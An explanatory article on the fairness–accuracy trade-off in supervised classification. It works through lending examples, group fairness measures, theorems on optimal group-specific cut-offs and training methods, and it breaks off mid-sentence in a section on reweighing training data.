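# Fairness and accuracy in supervised learning: the trade-off and the assumptions behind it

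## What is being traded against what?

The fairness–accuracy trade-off is the loss of predictive accuracy that can follow when developers require a machine-learning model to treat demographic groups alike by some statistical measure. The usual settings are lending, hiring, university admission and bail, where institutions act on a model's prediction of an outcome for each person. Many researchers treat the loss as unavoidable and study how to keep it small. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, dispute this, arguing that setting fairness against accuracy is a modelling choice that rests on value judgements researchers seldom examine.

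The subject grew out of data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, studied rules for decisions such as credit approval and showed that deleting an attribute such as race does not guarantee a fair rule, because other attributes, such as address, can act as proxies for it. Kamiran and Calders (2009), in *Classifying without discriminating*, changed as few records as they could in a credit-approval dataset to remove the bias. A model trained on the altered data discriminated much less, with little loss of accuracy. The argument reached the public in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its reporters found that the tool erred about equally often on black and white defendants but in different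 ways, wrongly flagging black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, drew on the same data in its *Response to ProPublica* and rejected the conclusion of racial bias.

### Predicting who will repay

Supervised learning means fitting a prediction rule to past cases with recorded outcomes. For example, a lender may have a list of features for each past borrower, such as income and years in work, and a recorded label, either repaid or defaulted. (The recorded label may differ from the true label, which is the outcome it is meant to record.) A learning algorithm adjusts the rule to minimize the average of a loss function over the training cases. The loss function assigns a number to each combination of prediction and label; the simplest one assigns 1 to an error and 0 to a correct prediction. Because a rule can fit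 the training cases closely and still fail on new ones, the lender tests it on cases held out of training. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the label.

Most such rules use a score, η(x,a), which is the probability of a positive label, here repayment, for a person with features x in group a. Suppose the lender tests a model on 200 held-out borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. For simplicity, suppose also that all of them received loans in the past, so each has a recorded outcome, and that the scores match those outcomes exactly.

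| Score | Group A: borrowers | Group A: repaid | Group B: borrowers | Group B: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 35 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The bottom row gives each group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive label. It is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. If the lender grants a loan when the score is at least 0.5, every borrower falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

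| Decision and recorded label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, repaid (true positive) | 54 | 30 |
| Granted, defaulted (false positive) | 16 | 15 |
| Refused, repaid (false negative) | 6 | 10 |
| Refused, defaulted (true negative) | 24 | 45 |

The rule is right in 54 + 24 + 30 + 45 = 153 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 76.5% on recorded labels. No other rule based on these scores is more accurate, so it is the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error for a given population and set of features.

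Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, but few lenders would. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. A bad loan costs this lender 82/18, or about four and a half, times as much as turning away a good customer. The same analysis applies when the two errors have unequal costs, but the cut-off changes.

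### Measures of fairness

Most group measures of fairness compare some rate between the two groups, and the difference between the rates is the disparity. The rule with a cut-off of 0.5 gives these figures:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, or statistical parity | Share of the group granted a loan | 70/100 = 70% | 45/100 = 45% |
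| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: share of repayers granted a loan | 54/60 = 90% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate: share of defaulters granted a loan | 16/40 = 40% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | 90% and 40% | 75% and 25% |
| Predictive parity | Share of granted loans repaid | 54/70 = 77% | 30/45 = 67% |
| Calibration | Share who repay at each score, for example 0.6 | 18/30 = 60% | 21/35 = 60% |

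The lender's scores pass the test of calibration at every level, while the decisions based on them fail every other test in the table.

Each measure has a rationale and critics. Hardt and colleagues object that because demographic parity ignores the labels, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements. Under equal opportunity, people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify in predicting crime. In crime prediction, the positive label is reoffending, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as dangerous.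 Predictive equality therefore protects people who would have committed no crime. Calibration matters to whoever reads the score because without it, a 0.6 would mean one thing for group A and another for group B, and a decision-maker would have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

### Constraint, penalty and frontier

A lender who wants both accuracy and a small disparity can pose the problem in two ways. The constraint form fixes a tolerance δ:

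minimise error, subject to disparity ≤ δ.

The penalty form sets a price λ on disparity and lets the optimisation settle how much of it remains:

minimise error + λ × disparity.

In the lending example, demographic parity requires closing a gap of 25 percentage points. Changing decisions about people close to the cut-off adds the fewest errors. Members of group B with a score of 0.4 default six times in ten, so lending to them is wrong 60% of the time and refusing them is wrong 40% of the time. Each switch from refusal to acceptance therefore adds 0.2 errors on average. Refusing a member of group A with a score of 0.6 also adds 0.2. Closing the gap takes 25 such changes. The lender could, for instance, accept all 15 people in group B at 0.4 and refuse 10 of the 30 in group A at 0.6, chosen by lot. That adds 5 errors among the 200 cases, and accuracy on recorded labels falls from 76.5% to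 74%.

On a graph of accuracy against disparity, the best rules form a straight line from 76.5% accuracy at a disparity of 25 points to 74% at a disparity of zero, so each ten-point reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by one point. This line is the frontier, the set of rules for which no other rule is better on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other. Many rules lie below it, and a lender using one of them could improve accuracy or fairness without making the other worse. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) defines the frontier in much the same way, as the classifiers that no other classifier dominates.

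Accuracy usually falls faster as more fairness is required. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, plot the extra error against the amount of fairness required. They prove that for a broad class of fairness measures, including the difference in acceptance rates, this curve never falls and is convex, so each equal step towards fairness adds at least as much error as the one before. Their proof does not extend to measures based on the ratio of acceptance rates rather than the difference.

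Whether the two forms give the same rules depends on the shape of the frontier. On a strictly curved stretch, each λ selects the point where the slope equals λ, so the lender can recover the same rules by varying λ as by varying δ. In the lending example, the frontier is a straight line. With disparity d written as a fraction, error along the line is 0.26 − 0.1d, so the penalised total is 0.26 + (λ − 0.1)d. Any λ below 0.1 leaves the whole gap of 25 points, any λ above 0.1 removes all of it, and at exactly 0.1 every point on the line ties. A lender who wants a gap of 10 points at 75% accuracy can get it by setting δ = 0.10, but no value of λ singles it out.

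Sometimes there is no trade-off. If group B had the same counts as group A, the most accurate rule would accept 70% of each group, and the frontier would shrink to a single point. More generally, Menon and Williamson state that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the best unconstrained rule already satisfies it.

Whether the frontier shrinks also depends on the fairness measure. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a perfect predictor, which would grant loans to exactly those who repay, satisfies equalized odds. Here it would violate demographic parity, because it would accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Equalising those rates would require 20 deliberate mistakes among the 200 cases, lowering accuracy by 10 points. This agrees with Kamiran and Calders's theorem that, starting from perfect prediction, each point of disparity removed lowers accuracy in proportion to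 the smaller group's share of the population, which here means half a point.

### Fairness measures against each other

Two theorems from the time of the COMPAS dispute often come up in discussions of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they concern a conflict between different measures of fairness.

Chouldechova starts from an identity that holds within any group. Write p for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

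FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both match, except in extreme cases such as an error-free rule. In the lending example, equalizing these rates widens the gap in PPV. Suppose the lender lowers the cut-off to 0.4 for group B only. The true positive rate in group B rises to 36/40 = 90% and the false positive rate to 24/60 = 40%, the same as in group A. The rule now satisfies equalized odds but makes three more errors. Borrowers repay 77% of the loans to group A and only 60% of those to group B, so the gap has grown from about 10 points to 17.

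Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores. Scores can be both calibrated within each group and balanced between groups only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Balance means that people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with a negative label. The lender's scores are calibrated but not balanced, since repayers average 0.75 in group A and 0.59 in group B.

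The COMPAS dispute fits this pattern closely. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. According to the records, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. She found that the tool was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the relevant cut-offs, as its defenders had maintained, but that its error rates were unequal, as ProPublica had reported. Because the recorded base rates differed, predictive parity made some imbalance in error rates inevitable, so the two sides were arguing over which measure should count.

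Accuracy does not appear in either theorem, and fairness and accuracy can trade off even when the fairness measures do not conflict. For example, group A might have 50 people with a score of 0.9 and 50 with 0.1, while group B has 75 with 0.6 and 25 with 0.2. Both groups repay at a rate of 50%, so under the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, scores can be both calibrated and balanced, as they would be if everybody received 0.5. Yet the most accurate rule accepts 50% of group A and 75% of group B, so demographic parity would still reduce accuracy.

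### Two kinds of assumption

All of these results rest on assumptions. A mathematical assumption is a condition that an author states so that a proof or an algorithm works. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) assume that risk scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without bunching at any one value. This guarantees that each group has a cut-off that meets the chosen fairness measure exactly, without a lottery. The lending example breaks the condition because 30 members of group A share the score 0.6, so the lender had to draw lots among them. The assumption matters little, because smoothing the scores by a tiny amount restores the condition and anyone with the data can check whether it holds.

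A normative assumption is a value judgement, stated or not, that a method needs in order to count as making things fairer. The most common one in this field is that fairness means equalizing some rate. The lender could have reached demographic parity by refusing 25 members of group A at 0.6, without making any more loans to group B. Accuracy would again be 74% and disparity zero, so this outcome sits at the same point on the graph as the one that gave 15 more people in group B a loan. Treating the two as equally fair is a value judgement that no dataset can confirm or refute. Cooper and Abrams object to equating fairness with strict equality on related grounds, since policies such as affirmative action deliberately depart from equal treatment to correct for past disadvantage.

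Their complaint that such judgements go unexamined applies to much of the literature, but not all of it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues state that they assume policymakers want the greatest immediate benefit, leaving long-term effects aside. Kamiran and Calders conceded in 2011 that when labels come from a biased process, "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable". They still evaluated against the recorded labels, because any alternative would have meant guessing which records were wrong.

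## Why does a fairness constraint lower accuracy in theory?

The simplest argument for a trade-off does not depend on what fairness means. A lender who wants the most accurate rule can choose from every possible rule, while a lender who must also keep the disparity within a tolerance δ has fewer to choose from. The best rule in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one, so it cannot be more accurate than the best rule there. With R(f) for the error of a rule f and D(f) for its disparity,

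min { R(f) : |D(f)| ≤ δ } ≥ min R(f).

A stricter tolerance shrinks the set of allowed rules further, because every rule with a disparity of at most 5 points also meets a limit of 10. This is why Menon and Williamson's curve never falls.

The same reasoning shows that no constraint can raise the best achievable accuracy, even an arbitrary one such as having to approve everyone born on a Tuesday. It does not show how large the loss is, and the loss may be zero. It also compares the best rule with the constraint and the best rule without it, both measured on the same population against the same recorded labels. A lender whose current model falls short of the best rule might still improve both accuracy and fairness. Finding the size of the loss requires knowing the best rule under the constraint.

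### One cut-off or two

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked this out for bail, where a court decides whom to detain before trial. A positive label means that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. They score a rule by the number of crimes it prevents minus c times the number of people it detains, where c is the number of prevented crimes that would offset detaining one person. Detaining someone with a risk score of η therefore adds η − c to the rule's score on average.

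The same formula applies to lending if we replace detention with a loan and crime with repayment. A loan then adds η − c, where c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. Hardt and colleagues describe a lender for whom c is 0.82. When c is 0.5, the rule with the highest utility is also the most accurate.

Their Theorem 3.2 gives the best rule with and without a constraint:

- Without a constraint, the best rule gives the positive decision to everyone whose score is at least c, whatever their group.
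- Under demographic parity or predictive equality, the best rule is still a threshold rule, but each group has its own cut-off. The cut-offs for demographic parity differ from those for predictive equality.
- Under conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic, such as the number of prior convictions, the cut-off depends on both the group and that characteristic.

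Without a constraint, the best rule is to select everyone with a score above c, since each of them adds to the total and anyone below c would subtract from it.

Suppose demographic parity requires the lender to accept 40% of each group. The most profitable choice is the 40% with the highest scores in each group, which means setting a cut-off for each. The same holds for any other share, so the lender only has to choose the share. As the share grows, the lender reaches people with lower scores, and each new loan adds less utility than the one before. Utility is therefore a strictly concave function of the share accepted, and exactly one share is best.

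The result for predictive equality is harder to prove, because the constraint concerns only people with a negative label. The proof shows that a lender can improve any rule that is not a threshold rule, meaning one that accepts some people in a group while refusing others in the same group with higher scores. For example, the lender might accept 100 people with a score of 0.2 and refuse 160 with a score of 0.5. Of the 100, 80 will default, and so would 80 of the 160. If the lender swaps the two sets, the false positive rate stays the same, but the number of repaid loans rises from 20 to 80. Any rule that is not a threshold rule allows a swap like this, because low-scoring borrowers include a larger share of defaulters than high-scoring ones. The best rule must therefore be a threshold rule. Since the swap leaves each group's false positive rate unchanged, the argument also works when the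 constraint tolerates a difference of up to δ.

A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, but it usually produces unequal rates across groups, because the rates depend on how each group's scores are distributed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found this even in two simulated populations with the same average risk, because one had more people at the high end. They estimate that demographic parity in Broward County would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%. They see a conflict between the usual fairness measures and equal treatment of individuals. Both can reasonably be called fair, whether or not the law permits separate cut-offs.

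### Where the cut-offs fall

Theorem 3.2 shows that the cut-offs exist, but it doesn't give their values or describe how they change as the constraint tightens. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) worked out both in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, using a result from hypothesis testing. A statistician who tests for an effect wants to detect as many real effects as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test ranks the possible observations by how much detection each one adds per unit of false alarm, and selects them from the top until it reaches that rate. Fair classification has the same structure when each accepted person adds a fixed amount to accuracy and a fixed amount to disparity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban call such disparities linear, and they show that the differences used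 to measure demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality are all linear.

The cut-offs follow from comparing the two amounts for one person. Let a = 1 stand for group A, which has the higher acceptance rate, and a = 0 for group B, and let π_a be the group's share of the population. Accepting a person with score η is wrong with probability 1 − η, and refusing that person is wrong with probability η. Acceptance therefore changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. It also moves the group's acceptance rate, by an amount proportional to 1/π_a, because one person is a larger fraction of a small group. This widens the gap if the person is in group A and narrows it if the person is in group B. With a price of λ on each unit of disparity, accepting the person is worthwhile when

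1 − 2η + (2a − 1)λ/π_a < 0.

The factor 2a − 1 is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. Solving for η gives the cut-off for demographic parity:

η > 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ/(2π_a).

For equal opportunity, only people who would repay count towards the rate, so acceptance moves it by η/π_1a, where π_1a is the share of the population that belongs to group a and has a positive label. The cut-off becomes

η > 1 / (2 − (2a − 1)λ/π_1a).

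Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) give both formulas in this form in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. In Zeng and colleagues, the corollary for demographic parity lacks the 2 in the denominator, although the theorem it follows from implies the 2. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) expresses the same cut-off in log-odds, the scale on which many models produce their output. The cut-off is then log((π_a + λ)/(π_a − λ)) for group A and the same expression with the sign of λ reversed for group B.

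To meet a given tolerance δ, the lender uses the λ closest to zero that brings the disparity within δ. If the disparity is already within δ, λ is zero and both cut-offs stay at 0.5.

### A lender with evenly spread scores

Suppose the lender now has a much larger pool of borrowers, half from each group. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. The scores again match the recorded outcome rates exactly, so the base rates are 50% and 40%.

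With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the lender accepts 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Its decisions match the recorded labels for 75% of group A and 71.25% of group B, so overall accuracy is 73.1%.

Since each group is half the population, the formula for demographic parity reduces to a cut-off of 0.5 + λ for group A and 0.5 − λ for group B. Raising the cut-off in group A by λ excludes a further fraction λ of the group. Group B's scores span a range of 0.8, so lowering its cut-off by λ admits a further fraction λ/0.8 = 1.25λ. The gap between the acceptance rates is therefore 0.125 − 2.25λ, which reaches zero when λ is 1/18, or about 0.056. The cut-offs are then 0.556 and 0.444, and the lender accepts 44.4% of each group.

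The loss of accuracy comes from the people between the old and new cut-offs. Refusing a member of group A whose score is 0.5 + s adds 2s errors on average. Added up from s = 0 to s = λ, this comes to λ² for group A, and the same sum gives 1.25λ² for group B. The average over the two groups is

extra error = 1.125λ².

At λ = 1/18, this is 0.35 percentage points, and accuracy on recorded labels falls from 73.1% to 72.8%.

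The gap shrinks in proportion to λ, but the number of added errors grows with λ², so closing half the gap adds a quarter as many errors as closing all of it. Among 10,000 borrowers, removing the first percentage point of the gap adds about 0.2 errors, and removing the last adds about 5. Full parity changes the decision for 625 borrowers. About 278 people in group A lose a loan and 347 in group B gain one, but the lender makes only 35 more errors because all 625 have scores close to 0.5, where the original decisions were little better than chance.

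The result also depends on group sizes. If group B were only 20% of the borrowers, the cut-offs for parity would be 0.521 in group A and 0.417 in group B, so the cut-off for group B would move four times as far. The loss of accuracy would fall to 0.21 points. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, explain that the best fair rule shifts both cut-offs by amounts that depend on group size, because smaller departures from the most accurate rule preserve more accuracy. In a small group, changing a few decisions moves the acceptance rate a long way, so making most of the adjustment there loses less accuracy.

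Other fairness measures give other cut-offs. The formula that Zeng and colleagues derive for predictive equality puts them at 0.516 and 0.486 here.

| Constraint | Cut-off, A | Cut-off, B | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | Extra errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Half the gap in acceptance rates | 0.528 | 0.472 | 47.2% | 41.0% | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 0.556 | 0.444 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 35 |
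| Equal opportunity | 0.556 | 0.444 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 35 |
| Predictive equality | 0.516 | 0.486 | 48.4% | 39.3% | 3 |

Demographic parity and equal opportunity lead to the same cut-offs here only because group B's scores are group A's multiplied by 0.8. Cut-offs of t in group A and 0.8t in group B therefore select equal proportions of the two groups, and equal proportions of their repayers. The true positive rates, which were 75% and 61%, both become 69%. With most other pairs of distributions, the two measures would require different cut-offs. Even in this example, they agree only at the ends of the curve. Halfway along it, the rule for demographic parity moves both cut-offs by the same distance, while the one for equal opportunity moves group B's slightly further.

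Requiring predictive equality lowers accuracy much less, because the false positive rates start out close together, at 25% in group A and 22% in group B. Imposing demographic parity lowers the rate to 20% in group A and raises it to 28% in group B, so the gap reverses direction and grows from 3 points to 8. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the fairness measure, even with the same borrowers and the same scores.

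### What sets the height of the curve

The frontier was a straight line for the 200 borrowers, but it bends for the larger pool. Menon and Williamson's analysis explains both shapes.

They treat unfairness as a prediction problem. If an outsider can guess people's groups from the lender's decisions alone, the decisions are unequal. Suppose that in the larger pool, the outsider guesses "group A" for everyone who received a loan and "group B" for everyone else. The guess is wrong for 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, an average error of 43.75%. The gap in acceptance rates is always one minus twice this average, which here is 12.5 percentage points. Under demographic parity, the average error rises to 50%, so the outsider can do no better than chance.

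This lets them write both goals as cost-sensitive measures, which are weighted sums of a false positive rate and a false negative rate, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the group. Their proof that the frontier is convex applies to measures of this kind. For the intuition, suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of two rules on the frontier to apply. The expected error is then halfway between the errors of the two rules, and the gap in acceptance rates is halfway between their gaps. The best rule with that intermediate gap must be at least as accurate as this random mix of the two rules, so the error curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. A ratio of acceptance rates does not average in this way, so the result does not carry over to it.

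How much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy depends on which decisions it reverses. Reversing the decision about someone with score η adds |2η − 1| errors on average, which is 0 when η is 0.5 and 1 when η is 0 or 1. Menon and Williamson show that the total loss is the sum of these terms over everyone whose decision changes. A constraint therefore lowers accuracy only slightly if it reverses few decisions, or if the people whose decisions it reverses have scores near 0.5.

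How many reversals the constraint needs depends on how far the features that predict the label also predict the group. This is clearest when the lender may not use the group as an input. The best rule for demographic parity then accepts a person with features x when

η(x) − c − λ(g(x) − k) > 0,

where g(x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to group A, and c and k are the cut-offs for predicting the label and the group. In effect, each applicant faces a personal cut-off, which is higher if the features point to group A and lower if they point to group B. For example, an address may help to predict both repayment and group, and a lender who relies on it will have a large gap to correct. Years in work may predict repayment equally well but follow the same pattern in both groups. A lender who relies on them alone would accept equal shares without any constraint.

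Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people who have a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to one group when x is above t and to the other group otherwise. If t is 0, the label and the group coincide, and the most accurate rule accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If t is 0.5, the same rule accepts everyone in the first group and a third of the second. The further t is from 0, the more fairness the decision-maker can have without losing accuracy.

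In this example the frontier is straight once it starts to rise, because x determines the label and every reversal is certain to produce an error. In a variant where the probability of a positive label increases smoothly with x, the frontier is curved. The lending examples differ in the same way. Among the 200 borrowers, nobody had a score between 0.4 and 0.6, so every reversal added 0.2 errors. In the larger pool, the first reversals affect people with scores almost exactly at 0.5 and add almost no errors.

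### A floor set by base rates

Computing the frontier requires the distribution of scores in each group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that needs only the base rates. They had in mind methods that transform the features until a second model can no longer tell which group a person belongs to, but their theorem covers every method. If a rule satisfies demographic parity, then

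error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender accepts 44% of each. In group A, the lender accepts 6 fewer people per hundred than would repay, so at least 6 refusals must be mistakes. In group B, the lender accepts 4 more per hundred than would repay, so at least 4 loans must be mistakes. These minimum numbers of mistakes add up to 10 for any common acceptance rate between 40% and 50%, and to more for any rate outside that range.

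At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference. If the rule only partly equalizes acceptance rates, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates drops by the size of the remaining gap.

For the lender with evenly spread scores, the theorem's floor on the sum of the error rates is 0.10. The error rates under demographic parity are 25.3% and 29.1%, which add up to 0.544. Without a constraint they add up to 0.5375, so the constraint adds only 0.007. Both sums are more than five times the floor because it is uncertain who will repay, so the theorem gives no evidence of a loss in accuracy here.

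The floor matters when prediction is nearly perfect. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could satisfy demographic parity and just reach the floor by granting loans to an extra 10% of group B, which would lower accuracy from 100% to 95%. Under imperfect prediction the loss was only 0.35 points, but accuracy was also far lower, at 72.8%. More accurate prediction can therefore increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity while leaving the lender better off overall.

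Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census and in which the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the floor under full parity is 0.197. A neural network without any fairness requirement had error rates that added up to 0.275, already above the floor. The authors then penalised the network to the extent that another network could infer a person's sex from its internal features:

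| Weight on the penalty | Gap in acceptance rates | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

The errors rose as the gap narrowed, as the authors expected, but the theorem cannot explain the rise. With the heaviest penalty, the floor adjusted for the remaining gap is 0.169, less than half the observed sum. Some of these models are also not near the frontier. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by less than half a point but added 3.5 points of error, which suggests that much of the accuracy loss came from the training method.

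The theorem is also uninformative when base rates are equal, because the floor is then zero, although demographic parity can still lower accuracy in that case. Differences in base rates are thus neither necessary for a trade-off nor a good guide to its size. The theorem does help show how errors may be distributed between groups. It gives both groups equal weight, whereas overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger one. If a lender can predict perfectly and one group makes up a tenth of the population, the lender could make all the forced mistakes in that group. Its members would face an error rate of 10%, but overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

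### Rules that favour lower scores

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that an optimal rule does not always accept people with high scores before people with low ones, although every optimal rule described so far does. The paper covers a much wider class of fairness measures, based on how much each decision benefits or harms the person concerned. For instance, a loan may help a borrower who repays it and hurt one who defaults. The fairness score can be any function of the groups' average benefits, taken over everyone in a group or only over people with a given label or decision. It can reward equality between the groups, but it can also reward raising the worst-off group or bringing every group up to some minimum, or give extra weight to disadvantaged groups.

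For all these scores, the frontier consists of rules with a separate cut-off for each group. The proof resembles the one for predictive equality. It starts with any rule that is not a threshold rule within some group, and changes the decisions at two score levels at once, in proportions that keep the group's average benefit the same. Some such change always increases the decision-maker's utility. The fairness score stays the same because it depends only on the average benefits, so the original rule was not on the frontier. The result covers partial as well as full fairness, and it applies to every technical method because it concerns the decisions, not how a model reaches them.

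However, the cut-off may work in reverse, so people below it receive the positive decision and people above it do not. This can happen when the decision benefits people with some scores and harms people with others. One of the paper's examples fits a medical treatment that saves patients who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who don't. A treated patient gains 1 if ill and loses 1 if healthy. The decision-maker gains 1 for treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, so would prefer to treat everyone whose probability of illness is at least one third. The paper measures unfairness as the difference in average benefit between two simulated groups.

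As the allowed difference between the two groups shrank, the best cut-off for one group rose from 0.33 to 0.42, while the cut-off for the other fell to zero, so everyone in that second group received the treatment. When the allowed difference shrank further, the best rule for the second group began to withhold the treatment from the people most likely to be ill.

The order of these steps depends on how much the decision-maker loses per unit of benefit removed. The second group is better off at the start, so one way to narrow the difference is to lower its average benefit. Treating someone with a 30% chance of illness lowers that person's expected benefit by 0.4, and the decision-maker loses only 0.05, or 0.125 per unit. At a 0% chance of illness, the loss is 0.5 per unit. Once the whole group receives the treatment, the only way to lower its benefit further is to withhold treatment from people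 who would gain from it. The decision-maker loses 1 per unit by refusing a patient who is certain to be ill and 2 per unit by refusing one with a 60% chance, so the smallest loss comes from turning away the patients who need the treatment most.

Few people would call that rule fair, although it lies on the frontier. A place on the frontier shows only that no other rule does better on both of the chosen scales, and the fairness scale may rest on a poor definition. Demographic parity never produces reversed cut-offs, because it counts every positive decision as an equal benefit. Equal opportunity and predictive equality do not produce them either, but Wilms and Heitz note that earlier research found them under predictive parity.

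Removing the group from the inputs does not necessarily remove the separate cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing algorithm trained on the Adult data without access to the sensitive attribute. At its most accurate setting, the algorithm treated equal scores much the same in both groups. When it had to reduce the gap in acceptance rates to 0.05, it accepted one group at lower scores than the other, presumably because other features correlate with the attribute. The cut-offs were gradual rather than sharp, but they had moved in the directions the theory predicts. Wilms and Heitz call this evidence anecdotal because it comes from one algorithm and one dataset.

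Their theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it excludes equalized odds, which requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to be equal across groups. The lender with evenly spread scores can equalize the true positive rates only by setting group B's cut-off at 0.8 times group A's. Group B then has the higher false positive rate, unless the lender accepts everyone or refuses everyone.

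## How do learning algorithms find a point on the curve?

The formulas for the best cut-offs assume that the lender knows every borrower's true score. In practice, a lender has a table of past borrowers and a learning algorithm, and must use these to find a rule near the frontier. The lender can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data but not the algorithm. In-processing changes what the algorithm minimises. Post-processing changes the decisions based on a finished model's scores.

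### Steps, slopes and stand-ins

The optimiser that trains a model usually cannot minimise error subject to disparity ≤ δ directly. Most optimisers use gradient descent, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The error count and the gap in acceptance rates give no such direction, because they are flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. For example, none of the 200 borrowers has a score between 0.4 and 0.6, so moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.51 changes no decisions and leaves both quantities the same. Both are also non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

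Learning algorithms usually replace the error count with a smooth convex function, which has no local minima worse than the global one. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum of the features, d = θ·x, which acts as a signed distance from the decision boundary, and accepts people with a positive d. A borrower who repaid adds log(1 + e^(−d)) to the loss, which is 0.13 when d is 2 and 2.13 when d is −2. A small change in θ therefore changes the loss slightly, even when it changes no decisions.

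*Fairness Constraints* (2015), by Zafar and colleagues, does something similar for demographic parity. It replaces the gap in acceptance rates with the covariance between group membership and d. With two groups, the covariance is

π_A π_B × (average d in group A − average d in group B),

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the data. Because d is a weighted sum of the features, the difference in brackets equals θ multiplied by the difference between the groups' average features. If group A has a higher average income and the groups are otherwise alike on average, a tight limit on the covariance forces the weight on income towards zero. The limit is linear in θ, so the whole problem stays convex and standard software can solve it. The paper also reverses the problem, so that a lender can fix an acceptable loss of accuracy and minimise the covariance within it.

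A small covariance does not guarantee a small demographic parity gap, because the covariance compares average distances from the boundary, while demographic parity compares the shares of people on one side of it. Error rates are even harder to constrain. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) uses the covariance between group membership and the distances of misclassified people only, but this constraint is not convex because θ determines who is misclassified. The paper rewrites it as a difference between two convex functions, a form for which efficient approximate solvers exist.

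### Before training: reweighing

Kamiran and Calders avoid constraints altogether by giving each training record a weight. For a record from group s with label c,

W(s,c) = (share of records in s × share with label c) / (share in s with label c).

The user counts the four combinations of group and label, computes a weight for each, and trains any learner that accepts weights. The numerator of each weight is the share the combination would have if group and label were independent.

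In one example, an employer hired four of five men and two of five women. Each hired man gets a weight of 0.75, and the rejected man gets a weight of 2. Each hired woman gets 1.5, and each rejected woman gets 0.67. After weighting, each sex has the equivalent of three hires and two rejections.

The weights work by moving the cut-offs. If repaid loans in a group have weight w₁ and defaults have weight w₀, the most accurate rule on the weighted data accepts people when w₁η > w₀(1 − η), which means

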